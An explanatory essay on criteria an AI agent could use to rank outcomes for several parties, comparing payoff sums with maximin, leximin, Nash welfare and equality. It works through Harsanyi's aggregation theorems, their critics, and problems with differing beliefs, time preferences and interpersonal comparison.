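# Maximising total payoff as a moral objective for AI agents, compared with egalitarian, Rawlsian and other criteria

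## Payoffs, agents and rules for ranking outcomes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. Examples include a chess engine and a language model that books flights or negotiates a contract. An agent's actions usually affect several parties, and often some gain while others lose, so its designer needs a rule for weighing one party's gain against another's loss. The most common rule is to add up everyone's results and aim for the largest total. It comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. It is also the default in AI, where most attempts to combine people's values use some form of the utilitarian sum or a plain majority vote, according to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024). Other rules put the worst-off party first, aim at equal shares, or multiply results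 instead of adding them. Still others require the agent to keep to certain duties whatever the total.

### Payoffs and objectives

A payoff is the number that a game, an environment or a model assigns to one party for an outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares the terms that game theory and reinforcement learning use for this idea. Game theorists define a payoff function for each player, which gives a number for every combination of actions the players might take. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, call the same number a reward. An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions given what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent's objective is whatever quantity its training or planning is meant to maximise.

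Outcomes for a single party can be ranked by payoff, since a higher payoff is better. Ranking is harder with several parties because each outcome has a list of payoffs, one for each party, and it is not obvious whether (12, 10, 1) is better or worse than (5, 5, 5).

The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two self-interested players both defect and get a total of 2, when they could have had 6. A game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. Garrido-Merchán presents the game as a case where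 criteria disagree, and self-interested play does lead to a different outcome from the one the other criteria favour. But mutual cooperation gives both the highest total and the highest minimum payoff, so the game is a poor test of how those two criteria differ. A better test is a case in which helping the worst-off party reduces the others' payoffs.

Payoffs are also distinct from welfare, meaning how well a party's life or situation goes for that party. A payoff may count apples, points or dollars. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which deals with people who hand decisions to artificial agents, accepts that people's payoffs in the model bear some relation to their welfare in the everyday sense. The artificial agents may have no welfare, or it may be impossible to know anything about it. An agent that maximises total payoff is utilitarian only to the extent that the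 payoffs track somebody's welfare.

### Five criteria and four outcomes

Economists have a general device for ranking lists of payoffs. A social welfare function turns the list into one number, and the outcome with the highest number counts as best. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) recommends the device for AI systems that ought to serve a whole society, with the warning that a badly chosen function does harm even when the people who impose it mean well. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the payoffs of $n$ parties. The main criteria are then these:

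- The sum of payoffs, or utilitarian criterion, ranks outcomes by $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$.
- Maximin ranks them by the payoff of the worst-off party, $\min_i x_i$.
- Leximin agrees with maximin until there is a tie. It then ranks by the second-lowest payoff, then by the third-lowest, and so on up the list.
- Nash welfare, also called proportional fairness, ranks outcomes by the product $x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n$, or equivalently by the sum of the logarithms, $\sum_i \log x_i$.
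- Under the equality criterion only the gaps between payoffs count, and smaller gaps are better.

Leximin is not strictly a social welfare function, because no single number can reproduce its ranking when payoffs can take any value. Instead, one has to compare the lists of payoffs step by step. Nash welfare makes sense only for positive payoffs, because a single zero makes the whole product zero and two negative payoffs multiply to a positive number. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) handles this by requiring every player's payoff to stay slightly above zero before taking logarithms.

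The equality criterion needs some measure of the gaps. Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, pointed out that a bare demand for equality singles out perfectly equal outcomes and is no help in ranking two unequal ones. The usual supplement is the Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences between all pairs of parties and scales the result by the total:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}$$

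It is 0 when all shares are equal and $(n-1)/n$ when one of $n$ parties has everything. That upper value is two thirds for three parties and approaches 1 as the number of parties grows.

*Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) and Garrido-Merchán's monograph both use "egalitarian" welfare to mean the lowest payoff. Maximising it therefore means following the maximin criterion, which does not directly concern the gaps between payoffs.

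Now suppose that an agent can bring about one of four outcomes for three parties.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Lowest payoff | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 10, 1 | 23 | 120 | 1 | 0.32 |
| B | 10, 7, 3 | 20 | 210 | 3 | 0.23 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 0 |

A is best by the sum, B by the product, and C by maximin and leximin. From A to B, the first two parties lose 2 and 3 and the third gains 2, so the sum falls by 3. The product depends on proportional changes, and it rises by three quarters because the third party's payoff triples while the others' fall by a sixth and three tenths. From B to C, the third party gains another 2, but the first loses half its payoff, and the product falls.

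C and D tie for first place under the equality criterion, although everyone is worse off in D. The Gini coefficient does not separate them, since it stays the same when all payoffs shrink in proportion. This is why hardly anyone uses equality as the whole objective, and researchers who build it into an agent combine it with something else. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes one such term, inequity aversion, which "cares about differences rather than levels", but the learning agent receives it in addition to its own reward, so payoff levels still matter.

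Going from D to C is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. So is going from D to B, where the third party keeps its 3 and the others' payoffs rise to 10 and 7. Maximin ranks D and B equally because the lowest payoff is 3 in both. Leximin ranks B higher because it then compares the second-lowest payoffs, which are 7 in B and 3 in D. This is the main reason to prefer leximin to plain maximin. Both rules still rank D above A, although D's total is 9 and A's is 23, because A's worst-off party gets 2 more units in D.

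A, B and C are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Someone who objects only to waste can rule out D but can't choose among the other three, because every move between them helps one party at another's expense. That choice requires a view about distribution, and maximising the sum relies on such a view as much as maximin does.

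Other criteria are intermediate between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum. The prioritarian criterion adds up payoffs after giving extra weight to gains for the worse off. A welfare floor is a minimum payoff that every party must receive before the agent maximises any total. A floor of 3 rules out A, and B then ranks first.

### The three parts of utilitarianism

Sen argued for dividing utilitarianism into separate claims instead of accepting or rejecting it whole, and *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) summarises the three. Consequentialism is the claim that the right action depends only on the states of affairs that result. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare (or "utility") in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that we assess that welfare by adding it up.

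Each claim discards information, and Sen and Williams organise their criticism around what is lost. Welfarism reduces everything about $n$ people to $n$ numbers. Sum-ranking then adds the numbers into one total, so A, with its (12, 10, 1), ranks equal to (8, 8, 7). Consequentialism uses the same impoverished description to judge actions, rules and institutions. Sen and Williams compare the people in such a calculation to petrol tanks in an analysis of a nation's fuel consumption. Some of this criticism is a little unfair to sum-ranking in particular. They blame it for losing the identity of individuals along with the distribution, but under maximin, leximin and the product, too, it makes no difference which of the three parties holds the 1 in A.

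When applied to welfare, the rival criteria of maximin, leximin, Nash welfare, prioritarianism and equality keep consequentialism and welfarism and reject only sum-ranking.

John Rawls, whose name usually goes with maximin, rejects welfarism as well as the sum. Sen noted that people often attribute the rule about the worst-off person's utility to Rawls, who did not hold it. Rawls's principle concerns what he called primary social goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Basic liberties come first and nobody may trade them for economic gain; priority for the worst off then applies to an index of the other goods. Sen also quotes Rawls's objection to counting pleasure regardless of its source. If part of the 12 in A came from the first party's pleasure in the third party's low position, a welfarist would have to count that pleasure in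 full, whereas Rawls would give it no weight. Computer scientists who call an agent "Rawlsian" normally mean only that it maximises the lowest payoff. When the payoff counts apples or money, that agent is closer to Rawls than a maximin rule for happiness would be, though it still lacks his priority for liberty.

Duty-based, or deontological, theories reject consequentialism itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with promises. For a classic utilitarian, a past promise matters only through its future effects, such as someone's disappointment if it is broken. Suppose the agent had promised the third party at least 5, a fact that the list of payoffs does not include. Only C keeps the promise, and a duty-based agent could choose C for that reason without comparing totals, products or minimums.

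According to the encyclopedia, classic utilitarianism comprises eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. The three parts are enough for most purposes here. Benicourt (2008) argues in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism* that Sen attacks a caricature of the theory. On Benicourt's reading, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick measured the good by happiness, understood as pleasure and the absence of pain, and never by the fulfilment of desire, and they regarded most rights and freedoms as pleasures in themselves. This dispute is about what goes into the sum, so one can agree with Benicourt and still use the three parts.

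### Training, judging and deciding

A criterion such as total payoff can have three different uses for an artificial agent, and results about one use do not automatically apply to the others.

It can serve as the objective when a developer trains the agent or a planner computes a strategy. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained agents on moral rewards, which are computed from a moral criterion instead of from the agent's own payoff. Their utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, its reward against a cooperator is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, its reward is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. This agent therefore gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

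*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI agent that plans on behalf of several principals (people or organisations) who discount the future at different rates. The agent's objective is the sum of their discounted payoffs. A designer who wants one principal to count double can double that principal's rewards beforehand. But no fixed weights can make the sum rank outcomes by the worst-off principal's payoff, because which principal is worst off varies between outcomes.

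Researchers also use these criteria to grade agents' behaviour, whatever objective the agents were trained on. The negotiation benchmark computes the highest sum and the highest product of payoffs the whole group could achieve if a central planner assigned the agreements. Mohamed and his co-authors trained agents in games where someone must do an unrewarded job, such as cleaning a river so that apples grow, or must hold back from a shared resource. They found that the configurations with the highest total return often left one agent with almost nothing. Because the total alone would not show this, they also reported the lowest return, and they selected configurations by Nash welfare together with the total.

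Finally, the agent itself may apply the criterion by listing its options, estimating everyone's payoffs and comparing the totals. Moral philosophers have long distinguished a decision procedure like this from a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right, and most utilitarians offer the sum only as a criterion. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus before every moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with investing, where total return makes an investment good, but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund and stop calculating. The essay *Act utilitarianism* makes the same recommendation about the principle of maximising aggregate wellbeing.

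In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) doubts that the distinction between criterion and procedure holds up for machines. Roff thinks it more coherent to use the two together, and likens a reinforcement learner to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. Both maximise, but an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up its own rewards over time rather than payoffs across parties. Other parties' payoffs count only if the designer includes them in the reward. The distinction is also harder to dismiss in a trained system, because a network trained on the sum of payoffs maps observations to actions and need not compute a sum while it acts.

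Language models come closer to applying a rule, because they can write out their reasoning before they choose. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a language-model agent to follow one moral framework at a time (utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based). The agent earns reward for choosing the action the framework recommends and for using reasoning cues typical of that framework. A model can earn the second reward through vocabulary alone, so writing about the greatest total benefit is weak evidence that it chose by comparing totals.

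## Arguments for adding payoffs up

Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act for everyone it affects, but he never explained why they should add them rather than combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took addition for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in papers of 1953 and 1955. Both of his main arguments start from the theory of choice under risk.

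Expected-utility theory deals with prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose that someone likes bananas best, then strawberries, then coconuts. If a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0, and this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry scores 0.7. Economists call such scores von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and a person who obeys the theory prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. To obey it, the person's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy independence, which means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of the two the person prefers.

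### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's 1953 argument is about impartiality. Imagine an observer who has to choose between societies without knowing which member they will turn out to be, and who has the same chance of being each one. The observer will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so a strawberry that falls to Bob counts for as much as Bob himself gets from it. If the observer obeys expected-utility theory, a society of $n$ people is worth

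$$\frac{1}{n}x_1 + \frac{1}{n}x_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}x_n,$$

which is the average utility. With a fixed number of people, the average and the sum give the same ranking.

If the payoffs in the earlier outcomes A (12, 10, 1), B (10, 7, 3) and C (5, 5, 5) are utilities, the observer expects about 7.7 from A, 6.7 from B and 5 from C. The observer therefore chooses A, accepting a one-in-three risk of ending up with 1. (Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, without the probabilities, to argue for a principle that favours the worst off.) The argument works only if Ann's life and Bob's can be compared on one scale and the numbers are utilities. If they were dollars, a cautious observer could rationally choose B or C.

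### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument does without the observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected-utility theory.
- The social ranking, which orders prospects as better or worse overall, obeys it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Addition does not appear in any of these. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example of two people and some fruit to show how it arises. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each, a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, and Bob's for a strawberry is $s$. On the social scale, bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. The problem is to find the social utility $x$ of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

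1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the tosses are equally good socially.
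2. By expected-utility theory, each toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. The first is worth $\frac{1}{2}x$. Therefore $x$ equals the social utility of (apple, coconut) plus the social utility of (coconut, strawberry).
3. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut in every case, he is indifferent too. So (apple, coconut) is worth $a \times w$, where $w$ is the social utility of (banana, coconut).
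4. In the same way, (coconut, strawberry) is worth $s \times v$, where $v$ is the social utility of (coconut, banana). Hence $x = wa + vs$.

For any number of people, the social utility of a prospect $p$ is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i u_i(p)$$

Harsanyi's theorem is not in doubt, but Peitler and Schlag (2024) report in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that his original proof contains a mistake, and they supply one of the many replacements. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention an assumption that Harsanyi left unstated for decades, that individual outcomes can occur in any combination. Later proofs don't require this assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

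Its conclusion is weaker than utilitarianism because it does not fix the weights. If the third party's utility counts three times as much as the others', the weighted totals for A, B and C are 25, 26 and 25, so B comes first. If it counts four times as much, they are 26, 29 and 30, so C comes first. Pareto indifference even permits negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, deliberately keeps this weak premise so that a sociopath's preferences can count against an outcome. A stronger premise, that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, makes all the weights positive. Making them equal requires the further premise that it does not matter who occupies which position, which presupposes a common scale for different people's utilities.

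The theorem requires the same weights everywhere, which excludes maximin. The conflict starts at step 1. Suppose one fair coin toss gives two people payoffs of either (9, 1) or (1, 9), and another gives them either (9, 9) or (1, 1). Each person has an even chance of 9 or 1 in both tosses, and the expected total is 10 in both. But the expected minimum rises from 1 in the first toss to 5 in the second, and the expected product rises from 9 to 41. An agent that maximises either quantity therefore prefers the second toss, although neither person does.

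An egalitarian should reject this step, because the second toss guarantees equal results. Greaves accepts, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for risky prospects. Harsanyi would ask whom the second toss is better for. If equality matters to Ann and Bob, their utilities should already reflect it, and if it doesn't, an agent that prefers the second toss is favouring a pattern of payoffs that is better for neither of them.

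### Weighted sums as an AI system's objective

The theorem applies readily to AI systems. If a system acts for several principals, maximises expected utility and treats two policies as equal whenever all its principals are indifferent between them, then its objective must be a weighted sum of theirs, and the designer only has to choose the weights. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe alignment researchers as appealing to the theorem in this way, and criticise them for it. They deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. If they are right, a designer could build a sensible system that does not maximise expected utility and whose choices no weighted sum describes.

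Applied work often adopts the sum as its objective. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a vector of weights on features of an outcome, rescales the vectors to the same length and averages them. Maximising the averaged function is the same as maximising the sum of the stakeholders' rescaled utilities, so the choice of rescaling determines how much weight each stakeholder gets. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) maximises total welfare subject to limits, such as a bound on the harm to any individual or group. Its experiments use people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

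### Tossing a coin for the prize

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967. Suppose an agent has one indivisible prize, worth 1 to Ann and 1 to Bob. It can give the prize to Ann, give it to Bob or toss a coin. The expected total is 1 in each case, so an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to toss, although a toss seems fairer because it gives both a chance. Breaking ties in favour of tossing would not help much, because if the prize were worth 0.99 to Bob, giving it to Ann would yield 1 and tossing only 0.995.

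Diamond objects to imposing the independence axiom on the social ranking. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, independence implies that any lottery between them is as good as either.

One reply is that preferring the toss leads to endless tossing. Suppose the agent ranks tossing above giving Ann the prize, and the coin lands in Ann's favour. The agent now has to give Ann the prize, which it ranks below tossing, so it ought to toss again, and so on. Pitis explains independence in a similar way, saying that once one branch of a lottery has come about, what could have happened on the other branch is irrelevant. But an agent that remembers the first toss can stop there, because it has already given Bob his chance, and "Bob loses after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bob loses without one".

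A defender of adding payoffs up can also accept that distinction if missing out on a fair chance lowers Bob's payoff. Independence then no longer implies that the toss is worthless. This seems a good reply for human welfare, since people do mind being passed over. It doesn't work for an agent whose payoffs depend only on prizes, unless the designer includes fair treatment in them.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

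Harsanyi's theorems first won acclaim as pathbreaking, but Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). Sen argued, in a critique that John Weymark developed, that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent preferences between gambles. Welfare may be a different quantity that rises with utility but not in proportion to it. If so, the theorems show that social value is a sum of these utilities, but not that it is a sum of welfare.

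Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a person whose utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2. Total welfare is 10 in both cases. A social ranking by total utility satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and still prefers the equal distribution, so in terms of welfare it is prioritarian. If utility is the logarithm of welfare, the same premises lead to the sum of logarithms, which is Nash welfare, and B beats A and C. (The expected product failed the test with two tosses above. The expected sum of logarithms passes it, so these two versions of Nash welfare part ways once there is risk.)

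On this reading, the theorem ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. If a guaranteed 5 is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or 0, then giving two people 5 each is better for society than giving one 10 and the other 0. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi must assume that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. A guaranteed decent life would then be no better than a coin toss between a life twice as good and one worth nothing, which the philosopher John Broome found implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend this assumption indirectly. They argue that Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes for its symmetry, though symmetry seems a weak reason to accept that implication about the coin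 toss.

Greaves offers a more radical defence. She argues that before decision theory, "welfare" had no settled meaning as a quantity, so nobody could say whether one improvement in a life was twice as large as another. Harsanyi used gambles to give it one, then showed that a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from that meaning. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her defence depends on whether there is another way to measure differences in welfare. For example, health economists ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this method assumes that welfare adds up over time. Most of the alternatives that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list need similar assumptions, which supports her argument.

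Even if she is right, her defence applies only to adding up welfare. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up payoffs measured in apples, for example, only if every party is risk-neutral about apples.

Harsanyi's third argument, which Marcus Fleming first developed in 1952, uses no probabilities. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, everyone else's situation is irrelevant to which is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, the social ranking must again be based on a sum of numbers, one for each person. But separability allows those numbers to be square roots or logarithms of payoffs, so the argument does not answer Sen's objection.

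### People with different beliefs

The proof assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what happens to an AI agent's objective when its principals disagree about these. In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

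Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this policy to splitting, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum of their payoffs with fixed weights cannot follow it. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$ and splitting it scores 20. The robot gives Alice everything only if $r$ is at least two thirds, and Bob everything only if $r$ is at most one third.

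The policy maximises a sum whose weights shift. Each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot observes. If the weights start equal, observing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3. In effect the robot settles a bet between the principals, and over a long series of observations it gives increasing priority to the one who predicts better. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy has this form. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the principals' beliefs agree.

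A designer may not want such an agent, though. Bob gets no cake because he was wrong about a colour he didn't care about. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because they disagree about the probability of red. For any single probability, their expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under the split. Pitis similarly points out that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent is better informed than its principals. One way to rescue the theorem is to evaluate everyone's utilities with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, so that Harsanyi's premises hold again. The principals' values then still count but their beliefs about facts don't, which is reasonable if the agent's forecasts are better than theirs. Principals who doubt that the agent forecasts better have good reason to insist on the bet.

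### People with different time preferences

Fixed weights also run into trouble when the parties discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with a procrastinator who has two objectives. Playing for a day yields 0.5, and the value of future play halves with each day of delay. Working for a day yields 0.3, and the value of future work falls by only a tenth per day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

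| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It repeats this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the combined preferences satisfy expected-utility theory and Pareto indifference, every objective has some influence, and today's plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences, then the combined objective must have the same discount rate as each individual objective. This is impossible if the individual rates differ.

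The solution is to let the combined reward depend on history. Valued from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work is worth 0.27, so an agent that keeps to that valuation will switch to work on time. To do that, it has to remember how much each objective has been discounted, which takes only one extra parameter per objective in Pitis's scheme. The objectives are still added up, but the reward for an action no longer depends only on the current situation.

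When the objectives belong to different people, the less patient party is at a disadvantage because its relative influence shrinks over time, until the agent works almost entirely for the more patient one. Pitis therefore also proposes a variant that gives up some consistency over time for fairness between generations. One could instead impose a common discount rate on everyone, as with beliefs, but it is harder to see what would make one rate correct.

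### When the premises nearly hold

A real decision-maker will sometimes go against a unanimous preference by a small margin, for example because it settles for an option that is good enough. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that its utility function still stays close to a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, the decision-maker's utility for $x$ is at most $\epsilon$ below its utility for $y$. Then its utility function differs from some such weighted sum by at most $\epsilon/2$. If its utilities range from 0 to 100 and $\epsilon$ is 4, the difference is at most 2 points.

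This makes the theorem more useful for trained systems, which seldom satisfy any axiom exactly. But the result relaxes only the unanimity premise. It still requires the individuals and the decision-maker to obey expected-utility theory, so someone who sides with Diamond has no reason to be persuaded by it. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) relaxes a different assumption by letting people leave some comparisons undecided. The social ranking is still based on weighted sums, but there may be several, and the ranking is undecided where they conflict.

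### The separateness of persons

Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the fact that persons are separate, an objection that has little to do with axioms. A prudent person accepts a painful operation now for better health later, and the one who suffers is the one who benefits. Utilitarians, he argued, extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. If an agent moves from C to A, the first two parties gain 12 between them, while the third loses 4 and receives none of the 12. Harsanyi's observer seems especially vulnerable to this objection, since the thought experiment treats three people's lives as three possible outcomes for one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the worry and would align AI systems with norms that the people concerned could agree on, partly out of respect for the individuality of persons.

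Harsanyi could answer that his premises begin with each person's own evaluation and leave no room for the interests of a state or a collective beyond those of its members. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about compensation. A better reply is that following the rival criteria also imposes uncompensated losses. In moving from B to C, the first party loses 5 and the second loses 2 so that the third can gain 2, and neither loser is compensated. If every uncompensated loss were wrong, an agent could not choose among A, B and C. Comparing losses one person at a time doesn't help the critic either, since choosing C over A leaves the first party 7 worse off, while choosing A over C leaves the third party 4 worse off. To prefer C, one has to hold that a loss matters more when it falls on someone badly off, which is a claim about priority rather than separateness.

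The objection to adding payoffs up is strongest when many tiny gains outweigh one large loss. Suppose an agent can give 0.01 to each of 1,000 people, but one other person loses 9. The total rises by 1, so an agent that maximises the total goes ahead. Utilitarians reply that the policy should be judged over many such choices. If each of the 1,001 people is the loser once, everyone gains 10 and loses 9, which leaves them all better off than if the agent had refused every time. This reply depends on people taking turns, so it doesn't justify the policy to someone who loses every time.

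## Whether payoffs of different parties can be compared

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights in the sum, and equal weights make sense only if a unit of payoff means the same for every party. The other criteria require different information. Suppose an agent can choose X, which gives two parties 4 and 1, or Y, which gives them 1.5 and 2.5. The table shows which option is best under each criterion, before and after converting one party's payoffs to another scale. The conversion doesn't change that party's preferences or which gambles it would accept.

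| Payoffs | Sum | Product | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: X = (4, 1), Y = (1.5, 2.5) | X (5 to 4) | X (4 to 3.75) | Y (1.5 to 1) |
| Second party's times ten: X = (4, 10), Y = (1.5, 25) | Y (26.5 to 14) | X (40 to 37.5) | X (4 to 1.5) |
| First party's plus ten: X = (14, 1), Y = (11.5, 2.5) | X (15 to 14) | Y (28.75 to 14) | Y (2.5 to 1) |

Comparing two options by the sum of payoffs requires a common unit across parties but not a common zero, since adding ten to one party's payoffs raises both options' totals by ten. Comparing them by the product requires a meaningful zero for each party but not a common unit, since multiplying one party's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten. In bargaining theory, that zero is usually what the party gets if there is no agreement, and Nash's rule subtracts it from the party's payoffs before multiplying. If the first party's no-agreement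 payoff also rises by ten, the subtraction cancels the change and the product favours X again.

Maximin requires that payoff levels be comparable across parties. To apply it, we must be able to tell whether the first party at 1.5 is better or worse off than the second at 1, but not by how much. Replacing every payoff $x$ by $-1/x$ keeps all the payoffs in the same order, so maximin still picks Y, but maximising the sum now picks Y instead of X.

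The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects these requirements to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that nobody is a dictator. Measuring each person's welfare on a numerical scale doesn't avoid this result if the scales can't be compared between people. Comparing levels across people makes maximin possible, and comparing units makes maximising the sum possible. The prioritarian criterion needs a common unit and a common zero, because the extra weight it gives someone depends on how badly off they are.

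Applied papers seldom state which comparisons they rely on. An exception is *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which is about limiting the electricity that households export to the grid. It assumes that households' utilities cannot be compared, because a common scale would require detailed calibration of the benefit each customer gets from energy.

### Where a common unit could come from

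Arrow said of adding utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to define a common unit that can be added. In the simplest case, an extra unit of some good, such as money, raises everyone's utility by exactly 1, whatever else they have. More generally, any adjustable change to the state of society can play this role, provided that a change of size $t$ raises everyone's utility by $t$. If no possible change would please everyone, there is no common unit. If there is one, a planner who relies only on comparisons in that unit, treats people alike and meets Arrow's other conditions must maximise the sum.

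For gambles over money prizes, several units can be used to compare people's payoffs. One is a small shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest. If that shift counts equally for everyone, the planner should scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. Another is a proportional increase in the chance of getting more than the lowest prize. Doubling that chance doubles everyone's utility, measured from the lowest prize, and so adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm. Maximising the sum in this unit therefore means maximising the product of these utilities. Other shifts that everyone likes lead to sums with other weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

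So three criteria that seem to compete are all sums of payoffs, in different units. They still disagree about which unit to use, and that choice determines how much each person's gains count. Caradonna and Raines accept that it has to be made on economic or ethical grounds from outside the theory. They don't claim that their units measure what people actually feel.

### Points, money and welfare

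Even when payoffs share a unit, such as money or points, it may be the wrong unit to add up. Suppose an agent has \$100 to divide between two people. The dollars add up to 100 however they are divided. But if each person's welfare is the square root of their dollars, equal shares give a total welfare of 14.1, while giving everything to one person gives 10. An agent that maximises total welfare will therefore share the money equally, even though it places no value on equality. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* gives this diminishing benefit from each extra dollar as the reason utilitarian ethics tends to favour equality in real life.

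Maximising the sum of game points is not necessarily utilitarian, because a point may be worth more to one player than to another. Suppose a trained agent maximises the total number of apples and leaves one player with none. This outcome counts against utilitarianism only if a fiftieth apple is worth as much to the player who gets it as a first apple would be to the player with none.

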